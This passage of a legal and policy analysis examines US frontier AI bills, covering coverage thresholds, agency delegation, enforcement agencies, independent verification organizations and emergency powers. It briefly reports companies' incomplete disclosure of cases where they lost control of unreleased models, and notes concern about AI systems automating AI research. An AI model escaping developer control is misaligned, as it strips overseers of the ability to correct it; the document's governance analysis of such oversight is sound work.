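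However, the bill's revenue and spending tests already protect small firms. Even if the Under Secretary lowered the computing threshold to 10^25, the startup would have only the lowest tier's duties until it met those tests. Protecting small firms is therefore a good reason to forbid the agency to lower the dollar amounts, but a weaker reason to forbid it to lower the computing threshold.

A two-way rule could also be predictable. Congress could keep the 180-day wait and let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold, but never below 10^25 operations. A company training with less than that would have the same certainty as under the July bill. A company between the two figures would have six months to prepare, and its new duties would be light.

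The one-way rule also gives an administration that dislikes the law more power than one that supports it. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next wants to return to 10^26. The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule, so the new official could argue that repeal restores the number Congress wrote. A company that would be covered again could answer that this lowers the threshold, and the bill authorizes only increases. The official's reading is probably better, since otherwise one official could permanently weaken an act of Congress. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether an increase can be repealed.

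Companies would also find it easier than safety groups to challenge a change to the thresholds in court. Federal courts hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury. A company that comes under the law because of a lower threshold plainly has one, but a safety group that thinks a new threshold is too high may not, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that strong opposition to a policy is not enough. An increase that ignored the bill's criteria might therefore survive with nobody able to challenge it. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes reversing the rule so that the agency could lower the threshold but not raise it. That would go too far, because the number of models above 10^26 is growing and the agency may eventually have good reason to exempt some of them.

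### California's annual recommendations

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state attorney general redefine by regulation which developers the law covers, but amendments in September 2025 removed that power. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists this change among several concessions to opponents, along with a higher revenue threshold and the removal of mandatory audits.

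The state's Department of Technology must instead review the evidence every year and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department can recommend a lower threshold or a different test, whereas the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary can only raise numbers. But its recommendations have no legal effect until the legislature acts.

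This arrangement suits California better than it would suit Congress. The state enacted SB 53 only a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and one party has large majorities in both chambers of its legislature. A recommendation to Congress could sit in committee for years. Congress could reduce that risk by committing in advance to vote by a deadline, with no amendments or filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. Each chamber could still change its procedural rules, so the commitment would not be binding.

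Congress cannot let one chamber approve or veto the agency's choice. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let either chamber cancel certain immigration decisions, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

### Four rulings and three ways to write the clause

Recent Supreme Court rulings limit what an agency can do with unclear authority, but they leave Congress considerable room to grant clear authority. Their effects differ for three versions of a coverage clause:

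- a fixed number, such as "a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations";
- an adjustable number, which the Under Secretary may raise or lower by rule after considering criteria listed in the statute;
- an open clause, covering "models the Secretary finds dangerous".

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

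A fixed number does not prevent such disputes. If a developer and the agency disagree about whether the computing used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts toward the number, a court will decide for itself. With an adjustable number, the court would decide whether the Under Secretary stayed within the statute's limits and then whether the choice was reasonable and well explained. The open clause lets the Secretary determine whether a danger exists, but a court would still decide what kinds of danger Congress meant.

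*Loper Bright* also left Congress a way to give agencies interpretive power. The Court recognized, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that some statutes "expressly delegate" authority to define a term. Others use words like "appropriate" or "reasonable" to leave an agency flexibility. The July bill delegates authority over "substantial modification" by telling the Under Secretary to issue criteria for what counts. Section 3 contains no similar instruction for "loss of control", so courts would define that term case by case. Adding "as the Under Secretary defines by rule" would let the agency set one definition for everyone.

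**Major questions.** The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base certain power-plant limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency relied on that phrase to set limits that would push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency that power. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims authority of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress.

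The fixed number is safe under the doctrine because Congress set it itself. The adjustable number is also fairly safe if the statute expressly allows changes and limits their size. Without a limit, the regulator could issue a rule lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^22, which would cover a very large number of ordinary models, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to allow that. The open clause is the most vulnerable to challenge. If a Secretary found every general-purpose chatbot dangerous and used the clause to license the whole industry, the companies would argue that such a large step needs clearer words than "finds dangerous".

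The Court returned to the subject on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A 1977 emergency-powers law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of goods after declaring an emergency. President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the words did not authorize any tariffs.

The ruling's link to *West Virginia* is looser than suggested by the headline of King, Farah and Clark (2026), *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine (the law firm Venable, 2026). The other three, led by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the statute. The three who used the doctrine also wrote that it has no exception for emergencies, but a majority did not join that part of the opinion.

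For a drafter, the majority's close reading of verbs matters more than the split. The 1977 law lists nine things the president may do, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and the majority found no power to tax in any of them. A court that took the same approach to the FRONTIER Act would be very unlikely to read "increase" as including "lower", so an adjustable number needs both verbs. The open clause has a bigger gap, because it identifies dangerous models without listing what the Secretary may do about them. A fixed number raises neither problem, though the rest of the statute still has to name each power it grants.

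The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. Congress may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning that it makes clear both the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers objected to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, because the commission decides how much carriers must pay into it. The Supreme Court upheld the fund by six votes to three, finding that Congress had supplied an intelligible principle.

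The case helps support an adjustable AI threshold because the statute describes the subsidized services as "evolving". The challengers argued that this word let the commission redefine its own program. The Court disagreed, because the commission could still pay only for services that are essential, affordable and used by most residential customers. Congress could similarly set fixed criteria for an AI threshold and let the regulator update the number as technology changes.

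The Court also rejected the idea that a delegation needs a numerical limit. A word like "sufficient" can limit how much the commission collects more effectively than a cap of $5 trillion would. So although upper and lower bounds on the computing threshold would help, the criteria for choosing a value between them matter more.

The open clause would be the easiest of the three to attack on this ground. The Court requires more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy", and the word "dangerous" provides very little. The clause might still survive. *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down for delegating too much to the executive branch, both in 1935. A court would more likely narrow the clause than strike it down. The plurality in the 1980 benzene case read a requirement of "significant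 risk" into a workplace safety law partly to avoid a delegation problem. Neither the developer of a suspended model nor the government would know how narrow the clause was until the litigation ended.

### Other ways to keep the law current

An automatic formula avoids delegation, because Congress would decide in advance how the threshold changes. If h is the number of months in which the computing needed for a given ability halves, the threshold after t years would be:

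10^26 / 2^(12t/h)

Choosing h is the difficult part because small differences in the rate compound. The table uses the eight-month estimate and the two ends of its 95 percent interval.

| Halving time | Threshold after 2 years | Threshold after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

After five years, the highest figure is about 210 times the lowest. Even the middle figure would cover models that cost less than $1 million to train at the chip prices used earlier, so many university laboratories would come under the law. The formula also assumes that an ability stays equally dangerous over time. A model that could break into most company networks in 2026 may be much less dangerous in 2031 if those companies have fixed the flaws it exploits.

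Congress could specify the method for adjusting the threshold instead of a fixed rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures inflation every month, and Social Security payments rise with it without a vote or policy decision. An agency could similarly publish a yearly estimate of training efficiency, and the threshold would fall as efficiency improved, though not below a statutory minimum. But AI researchers still disagree about what efficiency means, whereas economists have debated how to measure prices for a century. For now, automatic adjustment is better suited to the law's dollar amounts, which need only an inflation index.

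**Expiry dates** force Congress to revisit a law or let it lapse. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 limited its preemption of state laws to three years, Roll Call reported. An expiry date on the safety duties would be riskier, because Congress often misses such deadlines. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only briefly. Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was still held up the following June.

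A closer precedent is the program that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. It expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick vote to extend it, and federal inspectors lost their authority over more than 3,000 sites. This happened without anyone having to persuade a majority in Congress that the program was a bad idea. If an AI safety law had an expiry date, a developer that wanted to escape it would only need to delay its renewal. Congress could get the benefit of a deadline with less risk by letting only the coverage definition expire. The agency's most recent recommendation would then take effect unless Congress passed something else. That recommendation would have to meet criteria set in the statute, because the agency would in effect be making a rule.

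Faster rulemaking would keep the agency in charge but shorten the process. The FRONTIER Act requires ordinary notice and comment, which has an exception for "good cause", such as an emergency that makes advance notice impracticable. Courts read the exception narrowly. Congress has already exempted the Commerce Department's export controls from most rulemaking procedure. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of chips that passed tests for both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia then sold China a version with slower connections, and in October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test. The case is good evidence that companies will design products around a technical threshold, and it suggests that an agency can respond in about a year if it does not have to consult first. But without consultation, companies have little chance to point out mistakes before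 a rule binds them.

Drug law has a better compromise. Chemists used to evade drug bans by slightly changing a molecule, so in 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a new substance temporarily, on 30 days' notice, if that was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general must consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and the ban lapses unless the ordinary process makes it permanent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). On similar terms, an AI statute could let the Under Secretary extend the law for a year to a model below the computing threshold. That would cover the $15 million pathogen model without lowering the threshold for every other developer.

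A law that refers to outside standards could change whenever engineers revise their guidance. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". SB 53 has a similar clause and also lets a state office designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions. The June draft would have had a federal center write voluntary standards, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

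However, the clause does not require a costly test if all the leading companies skip it. Making private standards binding also raises a constitutional problem. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest, but it upheld a later one under which producers only made proposals that an agency could approve, reject or change. *Consumers' Research* applied the same distinction when it upheld the commission's use of a private company to run the subsidy fund. Congress could therefore let a standards body propose safety requirements, as long as the Under Secretary reviews each version before it binds anyone. Automatically adopting the body's future standards would be quicker but harder to defend.

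### Who should set the safety standards

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals asked Senate leaders to ensure that any federal framework would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI 2026). The signers include Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They cite incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents, whistleblower accounts, and companies' incomplete disclosure of cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

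The FRONTIER Act leaves much of this choice to developers. A large developer must identify the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", assess its models against them and publish the framework. A company that chose a high threshold and followed it would pass its annual compliance audit. An IVO could object, but only the very largest developers must retain one. Public Knowledge signed the September letter even though it had called the July bill the best proposal so far, which is consistent with preferring the bill to its rivals and still wanting it to go further.

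The case for leaving standards to companies is that nobody yet knows the right ones. Developers understand their own systems better than a new agency would, and testing methods can become outdated within a year. A mistaken federal rule would also bind every company, while different company frameworks would let regulators compare results. California accepted much of this reasoning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk without prescribing how. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

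These are good arguments against a government rule that dictates how to train or test a model, but they are weaker against a limit on the result. For example, the Under Secretary could require that a released model not enable novices to complete the main steps of making a nerve agent, and let each developer choose its safeguards and propose how to show that they work. Engineers can improve the tests without changing the limit. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it decides how much risk other people should bear, and technical expertise does not remove that conflict.

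The July bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary could impose such a limit. It authorizes "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", and an official could argue that these may include a particular limit on risk. A developer could reply that the bill refers to thresholds the developer uses, that its sponsors described the authority as narrow, and that Congress would not delegate such an important decision in a provision about documents. After *West Virginia* and the tariff case, the developer would probably win. If Congress wants the government to set binding limits, it should explicitly authorize "maximum permitted levels of catastrophic risk" and list what the agency must consider in setting them.

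## Choosing and building the enforcing agency

If Congress authorizes binding limits on catastrophic risk, an agency will have to write them, check models against them and defend them in court. The federal bills would give that kind of work to four departments, including one that does not exist yet.

### Comparing the departments

| Candidate | Proposal | Expertise | Existing powers over AI developers | Conflicting mission |
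|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: CAISI | Great American AI Act draft | Tests frontier models | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Promoting US industry |
| Commerce: export control bureau | None of the main bills | Chips, export investigations | Licenses and penalties for exports | Trade and diplomacy |
| Commerce: new office | FRONTIER Act | None until it hires | Those in the act | Promoting US industry |
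| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Network defense, infrastructure | Few | Needs the voluntary help of companies it would police |
| Energy | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Weapons science, supercomputing | Control of nuclear secrets | Builds AI itself |
| New department | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None until it hires | Those in the act | Would enforce a ban and also charter developers |

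CAISI is the obvious starting point because it already tests frontier models. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes it as the government's main hub for tracking advanced AI. But CAISI can't compel a company to do anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, enforces export controls and has investigators, licensing staff and the power to fine companies. Its fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million, many times CAISI's. However, its authority covers exports, so it has little power over a model that a company trains and uses inside the United States.

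The Department of Homeland Security would enforce Lieu's bill, largely through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency knows a great deal about network attacks but much less about biological weapons. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and its main experience regulating private companies was the chemical-plant program that Congress let expire in 2023.

Hawley and Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) chose the Energy Department, which has 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers and thousands of people cleared to work on nuclear weapons. It is the best place to test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, since the correct answers are secret. But in November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build its own AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission. Leading AI companies are partners in that project, so the department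 would be regulating its own suppliers.

Congress has dealt with the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained for years that promotion came first. In 1974 Congress moved the regulators into the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's other functions later became part of the Energy Department. The Commerce Department has a milder version of the same conflict, because federal law directs it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce.

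A new department would not have to promote an industry, but it would take years to build. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it could transfer staff from 22 existing agencies. Congress could transfer very few people to a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, slow hiring would also prolong the pause on advanced AI, which lasts until the department has staff and rules.

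No single department has all the expertise, so Commerce should write and enforce the rules, and the Energy Department's laboratories should run classified tests for it. The Commerce office responsible for the rules should be separate from the offices that promote exports and investment.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a current figure of $11.0 million and a request of $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. On any of these figures, the center is very small. If each employee's pay, benefits and overhead came to $250,000 a year, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain's equivalent has about eight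 times as much money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of the parent agency has also served as acting director since then.

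The July text of the House FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It creates its regulator in a single line of the definitions, which says the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The June draft of the Great American AI Act had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on LessWrong. The July bill dropped both provisions. Its only fees pay for registering large developers, so the Under Secretary could not use them to review incident reports or license IVOs.

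Even after Congress authorizes money, it must appropriate it in another law. Appropriators could fund the new office even if the FRONTIER Act named no sum, but the office would then have to compete for money every year without an authorized amount to cite. Obernolte has said that CAISI's work will probably need close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported.

Broader fees would be more dependable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If ten AI developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million a year. A company that just met the spending test for a very large developer would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and the fee would be 0.3 percent of that. Congress should set the fees by formula, because a regulator that must negotiate its budget with the companies it oversees will find it hard to be strict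 with them.

Obernolte's second bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously. A June 16 draft that fits this description, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), describes a purely scientific center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would expire after five years. The center could hire up to 15 experts on special terms, with pay capped at the vice president's official salary, which is far less than leading AI companies pay senior researchers. It would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

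One argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies will share more with people who can't punish them. But the June 16 draft goes too far by barring all federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the center when they regulate that company's related activities. If Congress passed both bills, a developer could disclose evidence of a dangerous ability in a voluntary test, and the Under Secretary might be unable to act on it. A narrower rule could bar fines based on what companies volunteer but let the government use the same information to prevent a catastrophe.

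The July bill's deadlines make the shortage of money and staff more serious. The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of regulations, but finding an Under Secretary, hiring staff and taking public comments could each take much of that time. Missing the deadline for IVO licensing would have the worst effect. Very large developers must retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary "first licenses an IVO with capacity" to take the work. If the office never licenses one, because it lacks staff or its head dislikes the law, that duty never begins. Congress could set a date after which government scientists must do the assessments if no IVO is available.

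### Who appoints the regulator

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates and the Senate confirms principal officers, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior officers" alone. The July bill's arrangement is therefore constitutional only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer. The LessWrong commentary points out that all the other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation, but a job title does not determine whether an officer is inferior.

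In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by Senate-confirmed officials. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it held that administrative patent judges did not fit this description because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court's remedy was to let the head of the patent office review those decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the appointment of a panel that decides which preventive services health insurers must cover without charge, because the health secretary could dismiss the panel's members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

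The Under Secretary would probably qualify too. The Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove. The bill also gives the decision on emergency orders to the Secretary alone. But it assigns rulemaking and licensing directly to the Under Secretary and does not say that the Secretary may review those decisions. An IVO that lost its license could argue that the decision was invalid for the same reason as the patent judges' decisions. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary review all the Under Secretary's decisions.

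Trahan's November revision would avoid the question by creating an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could question nominees about ties to AI companies and reject unqualified ones. But confirmation often takes months, so the office might spend much of its first 180 days without a permanent head. Congress could start the deadlines when the first assistant secretary takes office, and set a latest start date so that a president could not delay the law by failing to nominate anyone.

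### What independence is still possible

Confirmation does not protect officials once they are in office. For 90 years Congress could protect them by giving commissioners fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any of the reasons in the statute, and the Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Fixed terms would therefore no longer make an AI safety commission independent in the way Congress traditionally intended. Older cases allowed some protection for inferior officers with narrow duties and no role in policy, but an official who writes regulations would be unlikely to qualify.

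CAISI's recent history shows how much control the White House can take over an office that has no statute of its own. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. By October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, Sen. Ted Budd (R-NC) wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that it had been ordered to stop (Office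 of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Some people quoted in the Associated Press report see an advantage in this, since an office close to the president may gain influence and money. That may be true while the president is interested in AI safety. But the public can't tell whether a model passed its tests or the White House preferred not to discuss the results.

A statute can limit this kind of control without restricting the president's power to fire people. If Congress assigns a decision to a named official, a White House aide cannot lawfully make it instead, although the president can pressure the official and fire them for refusing. Congress can also require the office to publish test results by a deadline, with redactions only for security and trade secrets. H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the present silence, because the June 16 draft provides only that the director "may" publish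 evaluations. Requiring career scientists to write and sign the technical assessment behind any emergency order would also help, because a Secretary who overruled them would have to do so on the record.

Congress can also send information to people whom the president can't dismiss. The July bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and those who opt in can sue developers that break the rules. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. That office could not enforce the act itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not empower an official it can remove to execute a law.

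### Political misuse and capture

A regulator under presidential control could use safety powers against a company the president dislikes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

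The July bill would not have prevented that dispute. One clause makes emergency orders the exclusive remedy for an imminent catastrophic risk and binds even the president, but the Pentagon relied on a different ground. An administration that wanted to avoid the bill's procedures could also cite procurement or supply-chain security, so the clause protects a company only when officials acknowledge that they are acting on catastrophic risk.

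Routine decisions also leave room for favoritism, and they attract less attention than an order. The Under Secretary could demand extra assessments from one very large developer "at any time" and none from its rival. The bill specifies the purpose of these assessments but doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish reasons for ordering one. If it required the Under Secretary to publish those reasons and explain any difference in treatment between similar companies, a targeted company would have evidence to take to court.

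The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is unusually high in AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they employ most of the people who understand them. A center that depends on voluntary access can also lose it by being too critical. The Associated Press reports that critics worry officials may alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. The June 16 draft would add to the problem by requiring the center to get a company's consent before publishing anything the company provided.

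Publication rules, formula-based fees and access for the states help guard against both capture and political misuse of the agency. Weakening the agency to limit political misuse would make it easier to capture, while giving it more discretion to resist capture would create powers that a president could misuse. The FRONTIER Act also tries to depend less on any one official by leaving much of the technical judgment to private assessors.

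### How an independent verification organization would work

To become an IVO, an organization submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes the organization's benchmarks and test methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, which subcontractors it will use, and its staff's qualifications. The applicant therefore proposes its own tests, and the government approves them under minimum requirements set by regulation. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant a license.

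Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes this model, argues in the Office of Representative Trahan's *What They're Saying* that Congress should not try to write perfect, permanent rules. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, since a new IVO can propose a method the government would not have thought of. It could also produce easier tests if developers prefer the approved plan that is least likely to find a problem.

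Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's benefit-against-risk test. Read literally, the second finding is impossible to make, because an assessor can discover that a model is too dangerous but cannot make the developer fix it. Congress should instead require a plan that can reliably detect when a model fails the test.

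The developer then chooses its IVO. The bill says that a very large developer "shall retain" one, which implies that the developer also pays. For the separate annual compliance audit, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. It has no such rules for IVOs, whose work involves far more judgment, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO that wrote a critical report. If there were six very large developers and three IVOs shared them equally, each developer would provide half of an IVO's income from this work.

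Once hired, the IVO can see unredacted records and systems and interview staff, subject to reasonable security rules. It sends each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes to the final report before the government sees it. The assessment identifies failures and recommends corrections. The developer describes its response, and the IVO gives an opinion within seven days on whether it is adequate. If new information undermines a favorable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

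The developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not directly require it to adopt them. The Under Secretary may be able to require adoption, because the licensing regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". A developer could argue that those regulations govern IVOs, not their clients. Congress should settle the point, since a very large developer could otherwise comply just by explaining every six months why it disagrees with the recommendations.

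An IVO must lose its license if its plan was misleading, if it departs seriously from the plan, if it is no longer independent or if its methods become obsolete. It must also lose its license if a model it verified turns out to fail the bill's test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives IVOs a reason to look hard for faults, but also to report every conceivable one, since a long list of warnings helps protect them if something goes wrong. The government would then have trouble picking out the serious warnings.

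### Immunity from lawsuits

An IVO that holds a license when it assesses a model is immune from lawsuits over losses from that model's catastrophic risks. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Suppose an IVO skips half of its hacking tests, and the model then helps criminals destroy $2 billion of equipment without hurting anyone. The equipment's owners could not sue the IVO, even if they could prove willful misconduct.

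The argument for immunity is that no small organization could survive a lawsuit over a mass-casualty attack, and insurers have little experience to help them price the risk. Without protection, few groups might apply for a license. But Freedman wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under this clause a verifier that did a careless assessment would mainly risk losing its license. Congress could keep the protection for honest mistakes, allow claims for gross negligence and cap damages at the amount of insurance an IVO can reasonably buy.

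### Who should choose the assessor

Financial auditing is the closest precedent, because private firms check companies that hire and pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts that Andersen had not exposed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 46 percent of the audits that the board's staff reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the 2023 reviews show that registration and inspection alone do not make assessors careful.

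Anthropic's draft would give up even that much control, since its evaluators would need no license. This would be faster, because existing testing groups could start work at once and an understaffed office could not delay the whole system by failing to issue licenses. But nobody in government would check an evaluator's methods or independence before a developer relied on its findings. Provisional licenses for groups that disclose their funding and methods would be nearly as quick and would let the government remove a bad evaluator.

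Trahan's revision instead provides for the government to assign IVOs to developers. Good experimental evidence supports assignment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of their results. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

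The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment would achieve alone. Remeasurement was probably important, and it is harder for AI because inspectors cannot directly measure the chance of a catastrophe the way they can resample a chimney's emissions. But they can repeat a test of whether a model helps novices make a nerve agent. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Congress could build on that by having the government assign each developer an IVO from a qualified pool, pay IVOs from fees on developers and repeat a random sample of their tests. Assignment would give the administration a new way to favor or punish a company, so IVOs should be picked from the pool at random.

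## Powers to penalize, license and stop a model

An assessor's warning does little good unless an official can act on it. The lightest power Congress could give that official is to require a developer to publish information about its models. Outside audits, government investigations, orders to correct a problem and emergency suspensions are progressively heavier. The heaviest is a ban on releasing any model without approval. A heavier power can prevent more harm, but it also does more damage to the developer if it is used mistakenly or maliciously.

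The table runs roughly from the lightest text to the heaviest.

| Text | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a license | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An auditor and, for the largest developers, an IVO; the developer hires both | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | No |
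| FRONTIER Act, November revision | IVOs that the government assigns | The government can block dangerous models | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The government can block dangerous models | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the congressional texts, even though only the MONITOR Act requires approval. Their view is reasonable because a lenient office could approve every model it reviewed. The SAFE AI draft would also regulate research more than the other texts would. It would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research.

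### Disclosure, audits and the missing subpoena

Disclosure works only if the published information is true. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report, but the rule doesn't cover other publications. For example, a large developer that significantly changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days, and a knowingly false justification would not break the rule. Congress could extend the rule to everything the act requires a developer to publish. Criminal law already covers false reports sent to the government.

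Each year, an auditor reports on whether a large developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor can see the developer's records and systems and interview its staff, but can't punish anyone. The report could still help the Attorney General prove a violation, because the bill requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

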